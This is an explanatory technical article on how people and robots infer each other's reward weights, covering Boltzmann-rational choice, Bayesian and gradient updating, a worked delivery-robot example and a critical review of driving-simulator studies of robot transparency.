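# How People Update Their Beliefs About a Robot's Reward Weights, and What Happens When the Robot's Model of People Is Wrong

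## Reward weights, and the two inferences people and robots make about each other

Many robots choose their actions by maximising a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour. The people around such a robot rarely see the rule, so they infer it from what the robot does. A robot that helps someone must also infer from that person's behaviour what they want. Researchers in human-robot interaction model both inferences, mostly with the same few mathematical tools.

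*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a passenger in a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. Another car is in the way, so the self-driving car brakes suddenly and merges behind it, because it rates speeding up and merging in front as unsafe. A passenger who knows that the car drives defensively and puts safety far above efficiency would expect the braking, but one who doesn't may be surprised and possibly frightened, even though the car is working as its designers intended. The surprised passenger lacks a good estimate of what the car optimises. This estimate doesn't have to be an explicit equation, and can just be a feel for the trade-offs the car makes.

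### Features, weights and trajectories

A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour. The simulated car that Huang and colleagues studied had five: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. Each feature has a weight, which sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. A trajectory, written ξ, is a whole sequence of states and actions, such as one drive. If φ(ξ) lists the features added up over the trajectory and θ lists the weights, the reward is the weighted sum

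R(ξ) = θ·φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

and the robot takes whichever available trajectory makes R largest. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this linear form for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver trades one consideration against another. The form restricts less than it seems to, since a feature can be as complicated as the designer likes. The stronger assumption is usually that the observer knows which features are in play.

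A weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of its feature. Huang and colleagues gave their car a weight of −64 on closeness to the other car and −0.5 on distance from the goal, but they describe it as not overly cautious. The two weights are in different units because they rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1, but not closeness.

### Who estimates what

The passenger estimates the robot's weights from the robot's behaviour. The robot also estimates the person's weights from what the person does, such as giving demonstrations, making physical corrections or choosing between options. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the general problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine usually learns from a human, and Huang and colleagues treat the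 passenger's task as IRL with the roles swapped.

To learn from a person, a robot needs a human model, an assumption about how the person's values lead to what the person does. The most common one is the Boltzmann-rational choice rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it covers a great deal of behaviour if one treats each act as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set holds the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, it holds every trajectory the person could have shown. Someone who hits the off switch has preferred "what the robot did so far, followed by standing still" to whatever the robot was about to do. If each option c leads to a trajectory with reward R(c), the person picks c with probability

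P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β is the rationality coefficient. Take two options whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 0 the person picks at random, at β = 1 the better option wins about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time. Jeon and colleagues also derive the rule from a fairly weak premise. Suppose all we know is that someone's choices fall short of the best reward by some margin on average. The Boltzmann rule is then the distribution that adds the least further information (it has maximum entropy), and a wider margin means a smaller β. That makes it a sensible default. Whether people really choose this way is an empirical matter, and there is a further risk in the set of options, which the robot often has to guess.

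The robot's belief is a probability for each candidate set of weights. After each choice the robot can make a Bayesian update, which reweights every candidate by how well it predicted the choice. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes this update for a robot watching a person and for a person watching a robot, and the two formulas differ only in who is watching whom. People may do something simpler. The main alternative is a gradient update, in which the observer keeps one estimate and moves it a small step towards weights that fit the new observation better. Either account is also a human model when a robot uses it to predict what people will conclude.

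### Where the two inferences meet

The two estimates start to affect each other as soon as a person starts to teach a robot. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) points out that teachers generally have no access to the robot's internal learning state and have to infer it from behaviour. Their feedback therefore depends on both what they want and what they think the robot is currently doing.

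*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the first step of that route at +9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Ratings varied widely within each group, but the "bad" group differed clearly from both others. A learner that treated the average rating as a fixed judgment of the step would conclude that the step was good from the first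 group and bad from the other two. The participants were reacting to the dog's habits, and the experimenters did not ask what they thought it was optimising, so the study supports the point about reward weights only indirectly.

People also show a robot different things when they know it is learning. Dragan compares an expert, who heads straight for the nearest source of high reward, with a teacher, who visits two such sources so that the robot learns about both. A robot that mistakes the teacher for an expert has the wrong model of the human.

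Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, built a game that involves both estimates. Three robot scouts cross an unknown map for a human commander. Only the commander knows how much each of four goals matters: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. The scouts propose moves and explain them, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal. Yuan and colleagues track the commander's true values, the scouts' estimate of those values, and the commander's estimate of the values the scouts are acting on. The scouts learned the commander's values during play. But some explanations that helped people interact with the scouts did not necessarily improve people's sense of how well the scouts had understood them, so improving one estimate doesn't guarantee improving the other.

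Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a practical reason to want both inferences. They argue that a person who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding will teach it more efficiently, though they offer this as a motivation for experiments and not as a result. Most reward learning ignores this feedback between person and robot. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, object that standard methods treat the person as a "consistent oracle" with fixed preferences, even though people's expectations change with what the robot does.

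### A delivery robot and some mud

A small example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A delivery robot pays 1 point for every step it takes and w points for every patch of mud it crosses, so its reward is

R = −(number of steps) − w × (number of mud patches).

In the notation above, the features are steps and patches, and the weights are −1 and −w. An observer can see the layout and knows the weight on steps, but does not know w. The observer considers 1, 3 and 5 as possible values of w. The true value is 3.

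The observer watches the robot twice. The first time, the robot takes 2 extra steps to go around a single patch. The second time, it walks straight through a patch, because going around would take 4 extra steps.

| | What the robot does | What it could have done | Reward of its choice minus reward of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 2 extra steps, no mud | no extra steps, one patch | w − 2 |
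| Observation 2 | no extra steps, one patch | 4 extra steps, no mud | 4 − w |

At the true value of 3, the robot's choice scores 1 point more than the alternative both times. The example also works with the roles swapped, since a robot that watches its owner walk around one puddle and through another can reason from the same two rows of numbers.

### Why behaviour leaves the weights open

Suppose the delivery robot meets a patch that would take 6 extra steps to avoid. It walks through, and it would have done so with w = 1 or w = 5 as well, so the observer learns nothing about which of the three values is right. Huang and colleagues give a similar example from driving. On a highway with no cars nearby, a car keeps to its lane at the speed limit however it trades off efficiency against distance from other cars, so a passenger who has only seen it drive on empty roads can't know what it will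 do in traffic.

Geometry shows how much each observation can settle. If a chooser who makes no mistakes prefers trajectory ξ⁺ to ξ⁻, the weights must satisfy

θ·(φ(ξ⁺) − φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

This condition cuts the space of possible weights in two along a flat boundary through the origin and keeps one side. Further observations make further cuts, leaving a wedge in which every set of weights fits everything the observer has seen. Jeon and colleagues illustrate a single cut with a robot that has to get past a rug. A person prefers the path around the rug to the path across it, which rules out all the weights on which walking on the rug is good. Both paths end at the goal, so the choice does not show how much the goal is worth.

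Because every boundary passes through the origin, a wedge that contains a set of weights also contains all its positive multiples. A robot with a penalty of 2 per step and 6 per patch takes the same routes as one with penalties of 1 and 3. Only the ratio matters, so the example can fix the step penalty at 1. Yuan and colleagues similarly fix the scale by writing the commander's values as percentages that sum to 100%. The wedge also contains the case in which all weights are zero, since every route is then equally good.

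When people's choices are noisy, the robot can learn the scale of the reward weights as well as their ratios, but only if it knows β. In the Boltzmann rule, β multiplies the reward, so doubling all the weights and halving β changes no probability. A robot that knows β can infer the scale from the rate of mistakes, because people confuse two options more often when their rewards are close. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) reach the counterintuitive conclusion that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of this kind constrain a reward function more tightly than perfect ones. The result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

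Collecting more of the same data does not remove the ambiguity. Ng and Russell called it degeneracy and handled it with rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards that fit. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. The ambiguity is greater when a reward function can score every situation separately. If the delivery robot gains 10 points whenever it enters a courtyard and loses 10 whenever it leaves, the points cancel on any route that starts and ends outside, and the robot's best route stays the same. This change to the reward is called potential shaping, and it is the best known of the changes of this kind that Skalse and colleagues catalogue.

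The ambiguity is often harmless. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, it doesn't matter which one the robot learns. Skalse and colleagues find that this is mostly true when the robot will act optimally in the environment it learned in. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave some weights undetermined that another environment would determine, because the first environment never forces the relevant trade-off.

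Their remedy is to vary the layout. In one set of simulations, the robot crossed grids with lava, with penalties of 8 for standing on lava, 2 for standing next to it and 0.05 per step, plus a penalty for distance from the goal. An algorithm first chose informative layouts, then chose feedback within them. On layouts held back for testing, the robot had almost no regret, meaning it lost almost no reward by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. Spreading the same number of queries at random left clear regret, even though with demonstrations the random method used more layouts (7.1 on average, against 5.5). The choice of layouts evidently mattered more than their number. The simulated teacher knew the true weights and made no errors, which we can't expect of a person.

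All of this assumes that the observer's model includes the process that produced the behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot's reward also penalizes slopes, but the observer has never thought of slopes. The observer then takes each detour around a muddy hill as evidence of a large penalty for mud, and becomes surer with every hill. This is called misspecification. Because the true process lies outside the assumed model, more data need not correct the error and can make the observer confident in a wrong answer. This differs from having too little information, which leaves the observer unsure among candidates that include the right one. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorems assume that the data arise in the way the learner supposes, acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. People can also value or believe things that the robot's model leaves out.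 In slides for a talk, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan asks whether a robot could detect that its whole space of hypotheses is wrong, and suggests that it should start to doubt its model if the person looks too irrational under that model.

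## Bayesian models of how people infer a robot's weights

Suppose that the observer has the right features in mind and that the robot's true weights are among the candidates. Bayes' rule then fixes how far each new piece of behaviour should shift the observer's belief. The observer starts with a prior probability P(θ) for each candidate, watches trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ, and ends with

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ).

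The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate θ, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood, P(ξ | θ), is how probable the observer thinks trajectory ξ would be if the robot were optimising θ. Likelihoods of separate trajectories multiply because, once θ is known, seeing one trajectory doesn't help predict another.

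Bayes' rule doesn't specify the likelihood, which is the most important part of these models. Two passengers can both apply the rule correctly and still disagree about how cautious a car is after it brakes hard, because one thinks a cautious car would often do that and the other thinks it rarely would. The claim that people are Bayesian about robots therefore can't be tested without specifying a likelihood. Huang and colleagues propose several, and they give every observer the same uniform prior, so their models of people differ only in P(ξ | θ).

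In practice, nobody can compute the sum over every possible set of weights. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis that extends the driving study, uses 1,000 candidates drawn at random. Other systems use a particle filter, which keeps a sample of candidates and updates it as evidence arrives.

### Evidence from people who watch people

Psychologists tested this kind of model on people before roboticists adopted it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that an observer has a rough model of how a rational agent plans, and inverts it with Bayes' rule to infer the mental state behind an action. Its three experiments showed people animations of agents moving through simple mazes and compared the viewers' inferences with those of models that differed in their prior over goals.

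Later work extended the method beyond mazes. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning models can closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences, rewards and costs, and a single action can change an observer's estimate. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reviews evidence that the ability appears early. By about 18 months, children recognise that someone else may like different things than they do, and preschoolers infer a preference when a person's picks from a collection differ from what they would expect by chance. The paper's model uses a Boltzmann-rational likelihood.

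These results make it plausible that people watching a robot update their beliefs in a Bayesian way, but they don't settle the question. In a maze, the observer usually has to infer where the agent is going. A passenger in a self-driving car often knows the destination and has to infer how the car trades speed against distance from other cars, which is a finer judgment.

### Exact inference

The simplest likelihood assumes an observer who can always tell whether a trajectory is the best one available. P(ξ | θ) is 1 if ξ is optimal under θ and 0 otherwise, so seeing ξ permanently rules out every θ under which it is not optimal. With a uniform prior, the belief after any number of observations is uniform over the remaining weights, which are those inside the wedge defined by the observations.

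Going 2 steps out of its way to avoid a patch is optimal for the delivery robot only if w is at least 2, so the first observation eliminates w = 1. Walking through a patch when the detour would add 4 steps is optimal only if w is at most 4, so the second observation eliminates w = 5. Only w = 3 is left, so the observer is certain of it.

In the driving simulator, exact inference is even faster. Huang and colleagues found an environment in which each of the candidate weights produces a slightly different best trajectory, so a single drive identifies the right one. To make the same inference, a person would have to know the best trajectory for each candidate and notice differences that may be tiny. People don't see the exact state of the world, and they can't reliably distinguish a perfect trajectory from one that is very slightly worse.

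Exact inference also gives an observer no way to recover the true weights after wrongly eliminating them. Huang's thesis includes simulations in which the observer overlooks one of the car's five features, either acceleration or turning. The observer can then at best learn the correct trade-offs among the other four. Almost no sequence of examples taught these to an exact learner, because the car eventually did something that looked suboptimal without the missing feature, and the learner eliminated the correct trade-offs.

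### Five ways to be approximate

Huang and colleagues relax the assumption by measuring the distance d between the observed trajectory and ξ(θ), the best trajectory under a candidate θ. They consider two ways d could affect belief. Under a deterministic effect, the observer still either keeps or eliminates θ, but keeps it whenever d is no greater than a tolerance τ. Under a probabilistic effect, the observer never eliminates a candidate and sets the likelihood proportional to exp(−λd), which falls smoothly as d grows and falls faster when λ is larger.

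They cross these two effects with three measures of distance, each of which amounts to a different guess about what confuses people.

| Distance | How it is computed | What the observer finds hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | Reward of ξ(θ) minus reward of the observed trajectory, both scored with θ | Comparing the total reward of two trajectories |
| Euclidean | Average gap between the two trajectories' positions, moment by moment | Telling apart trajectories that look alike |
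| Strategy-based | Zero if both trajectories use the same manoeuvre, infinite if not | Seeing any difference within a manoeuvre, such as merging behind |

An infinite distance eliminates a candidate under either effect, so the two effects give the same model when the strategy-based measure is used. This leaves five models in total. Exact inference is the reward-based deterministic model with τ = 0.

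The measures can behave very differently in the delivery robot example. For a robot with w = 1, the first detour loses only one point of reward, so an observer who compares rewards would consider it nearly optimal. With τ = 1, this observer would rule out no weights after either observation and so would learn nothing. But an observer who compares paths by eye could tell a robot that walks around a patch from one that walks through it, if the detour were wide enough.

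The tolerance therefore matters a great deal, but Huang and colleagues chose it using a simulated observer rather than fitting it to people. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. For each model, they tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the value that led the robot to show the largest number of distinct examples, provided that these raised the simulated observer's belief in the true weights by at least 0.1 above its level after the first example. In a later sensitivity check, Huang found that when simulated observers were more conservative than the robot assumed by a factor of two, their belief in the true weights stayed close to zero whichever examples they saw.

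### Why one of the five is maximum-entropy IRL

The probabilistic reward-based model turns out to be an old acquaintance. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn reward weights from imperfect human demonstrations. Many distributions over trajectories match the average features of a set of demonstrations, and they chose the one with maximum entropy. When actions have predictable effects, it takes the form

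P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ·φ(ξ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up the numerator over every available trajectory. This is the Boltzmann rule with trajectories as the options and β = 1.

Now take the model of Huang and colleagues. With the reward-based distance,

exp(−λd) = exp(λ θ·φ(ξ)) / exp(λ θ·φ(ξ(θ))).

The denominator depends on θ but is the same for every trajectory ξ, so it cancels when the observer divides by the sum over all trajectories to get a proper probability. This leaves the maximum-entropy formula with λ in place of β. The formula is the same whether the noise is in the demonstrator, who sometimes falls short of the best trajectory, as Ziebart and colleagues assume, or in the observer of a perfect robot, as Huang and colleagues assume.

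The two forms agree exactly only after the division, which Huang and colleagues skipped in their experiments because it made very little difference there. It makes some difference for the delivery robot. Without the division, the first detour fits w = 3 and w = 5 equally well, since it is the best route under both. Dividing makes w = 5 fit better, because a noisy robot that penalizes mud more will take the detour more reliably.

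Ziebart and colleagues also explain why the formula scores whole trajectories. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, one route splits off from the other two, which share a road that forks later. If the model scores one action at a time, the first route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Scoring whole trajectories gives each a third. An observer who reasoned action by action would mistake an effect of the junction layout for a preference.

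They tested the formula on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, the formula's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 77% for the action-by-action model. This is evidence about how people act, but it doesn't show that people watching a robot use the same formula in reverse to infer its weights.

### The delivery robot, worked through

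With β = 1, a uniform prior and two options per observation, the likelihood of the robot's choice is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the reward difference calculated earlier (w − 2 for the first observation and 4 − w for the second).

| | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of observation 1 (detour of 2 steps) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Belief after observation 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
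| Likelihood of observation 2 (through the mud) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Belief after both | 0.245 | 0.51 | 0.245 |
| Belief after both, exact inference | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third row is each likelihood in the second row divided by their sum, 1.95. After one detour, the noisy observer wrongly favours w = 5. The second observation raises the probability of the true value, w = 3, to about one half, whereas an observer using exact inference would be certain of it after the same two observations. With β = 5 instead of 1, the noisy observer would give w = 3 a probability of almost 99%, so exact inference is in effect the limit of a very large β.

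Unlike the exact observer, the noisy observer learns more when the robot repeats a choice. If the robot meets the same pair of situations three times and chooses the same way each time, the formula raises the belief in w = 3 to 0.82. The formula is the same whether the noise is in the robot's choices or in the observer's judgment of the rewards, but this increase is easier to justify in the first case. Consistent choices carry information if the robot's choices are noisy, but an observer who misjudges the rewards of a perfectly consistent robot would probably misjudge them the same way each time.

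### The driving study

To find out which model suits real people, Huang and colleagues used each model to choose examples of driving and measured how much people learned from them. The simulator had 21,216 highway situations with three lanes and one other car. In two thirds of them the other car didn't matter. The rest fell into three classes, each with two possible strategies. When merging, the self-driving car could go in front of the other car or behind it. With a slower car ahead it could stay behind or pass, and with a tailgater it could change lanes or speed up.

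For each model, an algorithm picked the situation that would most increase a simulated observer's belief in the true weights, then the next best, up to ten. For the exact model, one revealing drive was enough. Before recruiting participants, Huang and colleagues tested each set of examples on each kind of simulated observer. An exact observer learned equally well from every set, including a random one. This suggests that exact inference describes people poorly, since people presumably learn more from some examples than from others. The examples chosen with Euclidean distance worked fairly well for nearly every kind of observer.

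They then recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned each to one of six conditions: exact inference or one of the five approximations. Thirty failed an attention check, which left 161. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations. For each, they picked which of four trajectories they thought best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The confidence score is this rating, made negative if the choice was wrong, so the most confident mistakes score lowest.

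The number of examples made no visible difference (r = 0.03). The choice of distance had a marginal effect (p = .07), with Euclidean distance best and reward-based distance worst. Whether the model eliminated candidates or only downgraded them made no difference. The deterministic Euclidean approximation had the highest score of the five and beat exact inference (p = .025). Most of the other approximations did little better than exact inference.

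The reward-based models in this ranking include the maximum-entropy formula, the usual choice for robots that learn from people. Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a wrong candidate when it would have produced a drive that looks like the one they saw, whatever reward the observed drive earns under that candidate. They also suggest that strategies are too coarse, since a car that merges inches behind another makes a different impression from one that leaves plenty of room.

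The statistical support is weak. Huang and colleagues picked the deterministic Euclidean model because it had done best, then compared it with exact inference. The p-value of .025 is no longer significant after correcting for the five models that could have won. They also report 163 error degrees of freedom for the analysis of distance, which is more than the number of participants and can't be right if each person contributed one score.

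A more basic limit is that the study measures which assumed model picks the most useful teaching examples. This is only indirect evidence of how people update, because a model can pick good examples even if it is inaccurate. In the simulations, the Euclidean examples also taught observers who did not use Euclidean distance.

### Random examples and the coverage finding

A follow-up compared the chosen examples with drives a passenger might happen to see. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences of eight situations, ranked them by how informative they would be to an observer who makes exact inferences, and showed the middle-ranked one to 33 new recruits, 28 of whom they analysed. The best model's examples scored higher than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). The single drive chosen under exact inference appeared to do worse than the random ones.

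The results on individual test questions showed why. People did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it, but if they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car merge only in front tended to conclude that it always merges in front.

Huang and colleagues turned this into a count of "helpful" examples. For a test question about merging behind, the count is the number of times the participant saw the car merge behind. If they never saw that, the count is minus the number of times they saw it merge in front. The count correlated with average confidence scores at r = 0.83. That figure is probably too high, because they defined the count after seeing the pattern in the same data, and averaging over participants tends to raise correlations. The relation is still strong compared with that for the plain number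 of examples, which had a correlation of 0.03.

They then changed the algorithm so that, once no further example would noticeably raise the simulated observer's belief in the true weights, it added examples of strategies it had not yet shown. They recruited another 63 people and analysed data from 53. Examples chosen with the best model plus coverage now did significantly better than the random sequence (p = .049), but random examples with one drive from each strategy did not (p = .159). Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage and a good model of the observer are both useful, though one p-value just under .05 and another somewhat above it don't show that the two sets of examples differ from each other. They also report a marginal overall effect of coverage (p = .07), but the F-statistic printed beside it (1.82, with 1 and 107 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about .18.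 The benefit of adding coverage to the teaching algorithm is therefore less certain than the pattern that inspired the change.

### What coverage says about people

If people only inferred weights, they wouldn't need to see every strategy. The weights determine when the car merges in front and when it merges behind, so a passenger who estimated them well could predict a manoeuvre without having seen it. The algorithm chose its first examples to produce a good estimate, but people still had trouble predicting strategies they hadn't seen. Huang and colleagues conclude that IRL alone does not capture how people extrapolate.

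The conclusion is reasonable, but part of the pattern is compatible with IRL. Before seeing anything, the noisy observer of the delivery robot gives a 65% probability to the robot walking through the patch in the second situation. After the observer sees only the first detour, this falls to 54%, because its belief has moved towards w = 5. A perfectly Bayesian observer has therefore become worse at predicting one strategy by watching the other. IRL does not easily explain why the problem persisted after examples that should have determined the weights, or why a simple count of strategies seen predicted performance so well.

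Huang and colleagues offer several explanations. People may learn directly what the car does in each kind of situation, without inferring its weights. They may infer a reward function with more features than the robot's. Or they may first guess the strategy, which they can do only if they have seen it before, and then guess the exact trajectory.

Huang's thesis tests the first idea with an exemplar model, in which a person facing a new situation recalls earlier situations of the same class and expects the car to do something similar. A hybrid model computes one probability from the estimated weights and another from the remembered examples, and uses the smaller, so the modelled person expects a manoeuvre only if both the weights and the examples support it. This test is more direct than the teaching study because it compares each model's predictions with participants' ratings of the trajectories.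 The correlations with the ratings were 0.34 to 0.40 for the five inference models, 0.40 for the exemplar model, and 0.40 to 0.61 for the hybrids, so even the best hybrid accounts for little more than a third of the variation. The hybrid still needs a test on new data, because the ratings came from the studies that had prompted the idea.

### Inference in some tasks, imitation in others

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found a similar mixture in quite different tasks. The researchers showed 147 people examples of a program's decisions and asked them to predict nine more. In one task, the program chose drug treatments based on bar charts of blood measurements. In the other, it moved around a grid of coloured tiles, valuing some more than others. An algorithm had chosen the examples to suit either someone who infers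 rewards or someone who imitates the closest known case.

Participants afterwards described how they had made their predictions. In the medical task, 78% said they matched new charts to similar old ones, and only one person described anything like inferring a goal. Examples chosen for imitators also worked better there, with 45% of predictions correct against 33% for the other examples (guessing would give 25%). On the grid, 27% said they worked out the program's goal and 15% described imitation, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who worked out a goal got 66% of predictions right, compared with 27% for the imitators, but the kind of learner the algorithm had chosen the examples for made no difference on the grid. Lage and colleagues suspect that people fall back on imitation when a task is unfamiliar. IRL also requires seeing what each action would lead to, which was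 hard in the medical task.

People don't always imitate others when they could. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which participants watched two other people play three slot machines that paid out in food. One player shared the participant's tastes and the other did not, so copying the second would have been a poor strategy. Participants used their knowledge of each player's tastes to infer what the machines contained, and inverse reinforcement learning described their behaviour better than imitation did. They knew the players' preferences but not the outcomes, which is the reverse of a passenger's problem. The experiment still shows that people can reason backwards from a choice when copying it would mislead them.

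The choice of likelihood may even matter less than what people think a robot could be optimising. Some of Lage and colleagues' participants thought the program was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only tile colour mattered. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) collected people's interpretations of robots that were still learning a task. Many attributed goals to the robot, such as pushing a box quickly, while one participant doubted that it had "any idea of a goal in mind". When people explain each other's behaviour, they also consider factors that a robot's designer might leave out. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read stories about sharing food. If two people in a formal relationship bit from the same burrito, participants were more likely to infer that a less intimate way of sharing would have taken effort,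 for instance because the utensils were far away. Only a model that included social discomfort as well as reward and physical effort reproduced this pattern.

Huang's simulations suggest that missing features impair learning more than extra ones. Observers who ignored acceleration or turning learned much less from the car's examples, whereas observers who considered a feature that the car ignored learned as well as they did without it. The second result is partly due to scoring, because Huang counted an observer as correct whatever weight they gave the extra feature. The results for simulated observers who ignored acceleration also resembled those of the real participants. Huang thinks that people may have overlooked the car's acceleration because they watched it on video and could not feel it.

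### Asking people what they believe

A more direct way to study updating is to ask people for their beliefs as they watch. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, did this with 60 people who followed a robot taxi's schedule. The taxi had to collect four of eight guests, and distant guests paid twice as much as nearby ones. Participants knew that the taxi had traffic information they lacked. Hanni and Zhang told them it was early morning so that they would expect light traffic, but traffic was heavy. They asked participants for their estimate before the first pick-up and after each one.

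Each participant saw one of three schedules. People came to believe that traffic was heavy when the taxi collected one distant guest and then three nearby ones, and light when it collected only distant guests. The highest-earning schedule, which alternated between distant and nearby guests, left opinions divided. Hanni and Zhang's model has the observer update by Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann likelihood, in which plans become less probable as their cost rises above the minimum. People's beliefs moved in the directions such a model would predict. But the study does not compare the size of each shift with the model's prediction, and participants were estimating traffic and already knew the taxi's pay.

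Bayesian IRL is still a standard model of the human observer. A method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses it to estimate what a user believes about an agent's reward after seeing selected demonstrations. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also starts from an IRL learner, but describes human learning as "more multi-faceted" and adds techniques from education to suit how people learn.

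## Gradient-based and learned models of human updating

Keeping a probability for every candidate set of weights is demanding for a passenger. The gradient update is less demanding because the passenger adjusts only one estimate.

For an observer who uses the Boltzmann rule with a linear reward, the direction of each step has a simple formula. The log-probability of a trajectory ξ is

log P(ξ | θ) = β θ·φ(ξ) − log Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(β θ·φ(ξ′)),

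where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the robot could have taken. As θ changes, the first term changes at the rate β φ(ξ). The second changes at the rate

Σ β φ(ξ′) exp(β θ·φ(ξ′)) / Z(θ) = β Σ P(ξ′ | θ) φ(ξ′).

The sum on the right averages the features over everything the robot might do, weighting each trajectory by how likely the observer thinks it is. These are the expected features, E[φ | θ]. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the gradient, β (φ(ξ) − E[φ | θ]), and the observer takes a step along it:

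θ_new = θ_old + η (φ(ξ) − E[φ | θ_old]).

The step size η includes the factor β. The new estimate equals the old one plus η times (observed features minus expected features). If a car keeps further from other cars than a passenger expected but turns about as much as expected, the passenger raises the weight on distance and leaves the weight on turning about the same.

Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this update for a learner who sees demonstrations a few at a time. They note that the log-likelihood is concave, so an algorithm that repeatedly goes over the same demonstrations can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. A person who takes one step per observation and then forgets the observation has no such guarantee. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a version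 that doesn't require linear rewards.

The hard part for a person would be estimating the expected features, which depend on all the other trajectories the robot could have taken. Robots that use this rule to learn from people can estimate these features by sampling trajectories under the current weights, as in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022). A passenger might do something similar by imagining a few other ways the drive could have gone.

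### The delivery robot with a single estimate

In the delivery robot's reward, w multiplies minus the number of mud patches, so the update for w is

w_new = w_old + η (expected mud − observed mud).

Take an observer who starts at w = 3, with β = 1 and η = 1.

| | Estimate before | Expected mud patches | Observed mud patches | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 (detour of 2 steps) | 3 | 0.269 | 0 | 3.27 |
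| Observation 2 (through the mud) | 3.27 | 0.675 | 1 | 2.94 |

At w = 3, the observer gives the robot a 26.9% chance of walking through the first patch. When the robot goes around, the observer concludes that mud matters slightly more. This makes the second choice slightly more surprising, so the step back is larger than the step forward. The noisy Bayesian observer's average estimate also starts at 3, rises to 3.70, and then returns to exactly 3.

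The gradient observer has no measure of uncertainty. If the robot keeps meeting the same two situations and making the same choices, the Bayesian observer becomes steadily more certain that w is 3, while the gradient observer's estimate ends up oscillating indefinitely between about 2.85 and 3.15. A step size that shrinks over time would let the estimate settle, and Troussard and colleagues give their simulated learners a step size of 1/t at step t. But this schedule does not depend on how informative the observations were.

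A single estimate also cannot represent two rival explanations. If a passenger suspects that a car is either very timid or quite aggressive, a Bayesian belief can put half its probability on each. A gradient observer has only one set of weights, possibly a middling one that the passenger would consider unlikely.

### An observer who ignores small surprises

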